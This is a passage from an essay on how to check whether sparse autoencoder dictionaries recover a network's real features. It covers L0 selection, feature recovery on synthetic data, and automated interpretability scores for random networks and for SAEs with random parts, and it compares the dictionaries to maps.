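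On a real network, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents also predicted labelled properties best near that L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence they are too sparse.

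Other evidence points to different L0 values. In Gemma Scope, the best latents for first letters came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. Dictionaries trained with different seeds also agree less when L0 is higher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. They suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

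### Recovering 3,200 known features

An SAE with the right width and L0 can still learn the wrong dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true values, and compared four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input.

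When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the right answer. The other designs found worse dictionaries rather than equally good alternatives, and their explained variance gave little sign of how wrong they were.

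The team then made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in real networks. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The three weaker designs each recovered fewer than 300 of the 3,200 features, though their dictionaries had room for all of them. Unless many of their latents were duplicates, about nine in ten corresponded to no feature at all. A defender could compare these dictionaries to a small-scale map that shows only the cities, and the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues also predicts that common features come first. But such a map only leaves out villages, whereas these dictionaries also added ones that don't exist.

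It isn't clear how well this result carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the features in their test occur independently, which should make them easier to recover than real ones. The test may be harder in another way, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the dictionaries they trained on Gemma had one active latent for about every 14. BatchTopK recovered every feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature test, but that test didn't involve superposition, because the features were perpendicular and there were fewer features than dimensions.

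Korznikov and colleagues also tried the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data with correlated features. They measured each true feature's similarity to its closest latent. With 100 latents active, the average similarity was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance.

### Dictionaries of untrained networks

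Researchers often judge latents from real networks by how well people or language models can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several untrained or scrambled versions of those models. One version was the model before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

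As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description based on examples, then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

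One reply is that a random network can pass on structure that was already in its input. Suppose an embedding is a sum of a few directions, $Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of the token's properties and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

which has the same sparse list $z$ and only changes the directions. An SAE could therefore find real properties of the text in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network can make its input easier to describe sparsely, even when the input is random noise, but they don't know which effect explains their main result.

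This reply is a good defence of the latents but not of the map comparison. If it is right, the latents accurately describe the text, so they are not artifacts. But the comparison requires dictionaries to describe features of the network, and these latents would describe the text instead.

Another reply is that average scores hide real differences. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, and most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. But a wide spread does not prove abstraction, because it was also high throughout the control, where latents had no consistent tokens to respond to.

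The comparison of seeds on an untrained GPT-2 also found a large difference that was not visible in the labels. So dictionaries of trained networks seem to contain something learned, but a convincing label on a single latent is weak evidence that the network learned the property the label describes.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar test to the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on real activations but froze or constrained part of each one. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder weights stayed fixed at random values, while the directions and the activation thresholds could change.

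These are the average results over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries of layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

| | Variance explained | Predicting a property from one latent | Predicting it from five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
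| Encoder weights fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The prediction tests cover properties such as a text's language or sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the latent activity for "Paris" with activity for "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

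A language model given only a latent's description could identify which passages activated the latent with 90% accuracy for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near their random start. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

This label test would rarely detect absorption. It uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, and few random passages would contain one of the exceptions. A "starts with S" latent could score well because none of the passages contained the word "short".

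Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, and they direct this criticism at the scores, not at SAEs in general. But their claim that the restricted dictionaries "match" fully trained ones is too strong, because it relies on picking the best restricted version for each score, and no single version did well on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at predicting a property from one latent in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at editing in 20 of 30.

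Some of the close editing scores mean little. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance and predicted properties no better than chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. In layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Layer 12 is therefore the only one of the three where the editing test is very informative about the dictionaries.

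A latent kept near its random starting direction can also lean strongly towards a feature of the network, though it can almost never match one exactly. If its similarity to the starting direction is 0.8, it can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the team raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the variance explained fell to 0.69, but the prediction and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. Even then, a latent could have a similarity of about 0.31 to a feature.

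The version with fixed directions avoids this problem. It explained about a third less variance than the trained dictionary but did almost as well at predicting a property from one latent. Its encoder could still learn when each latent should be active, which is all the prediction test uses. So a latent can be active in the right places even though its direction is essentially random. Evidence about when a latent is active, including a good label, therefore cannot show that the network uses its direction.

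TopK's strong results on artificial data give some reason to hope that better designs will solve these problems. Korznikov and colleagues doubt this, because they attribute those results to the simplicity of the artificial data, and because restricted TopK dictionaries also scored close to the fully trained one on Gemma. Their argument is weak, because the Gemma comparison relies on the same scores that they have shown to be poor at detecting real features.

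### What is still missing on a real network

The first-letter test is the experiment most like the way USGS checks its maps. Chanin and colleagues trained the probes without using the dictionary, so the probes served as the independent survey. But letters, like the road intersections that USGS checks, are easy to test and may not be typical. Nearly every word has its own spelling as well as a first letter, so absorption may be more common for letters than for most concepts.

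Researchers know all the true features in artificial data because they created them. Tests on these data can show whether an SAE would find a network's features if activations were sums of fixed directions, but they can't show that a language model's activations have this form. Tests on untrained networks show which results a researcher could get without any learned features.

These experiments supply only some of the rules needed to relate a dictionary to the network's features. If L0 is too low, each latent should contain some of the features that often occur with its own, and negative amounts of those that rarely do. To use this rule to correct a real latent, a researcher would need to know which features the network has and how often they occur together, which is what the dictionary was supposed to reveal. The experiments also don't make a latent's label more like a map's legend.

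Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using their similarity measure alongside tests on labelled examples where these exist. There may be none for networks trained on biological or chemical data, so the measure could be the only practical check on L0. A dictionary might reveal something in these networks that nobody knew to look for, but a spurious feature would also be hardest to recognise there.
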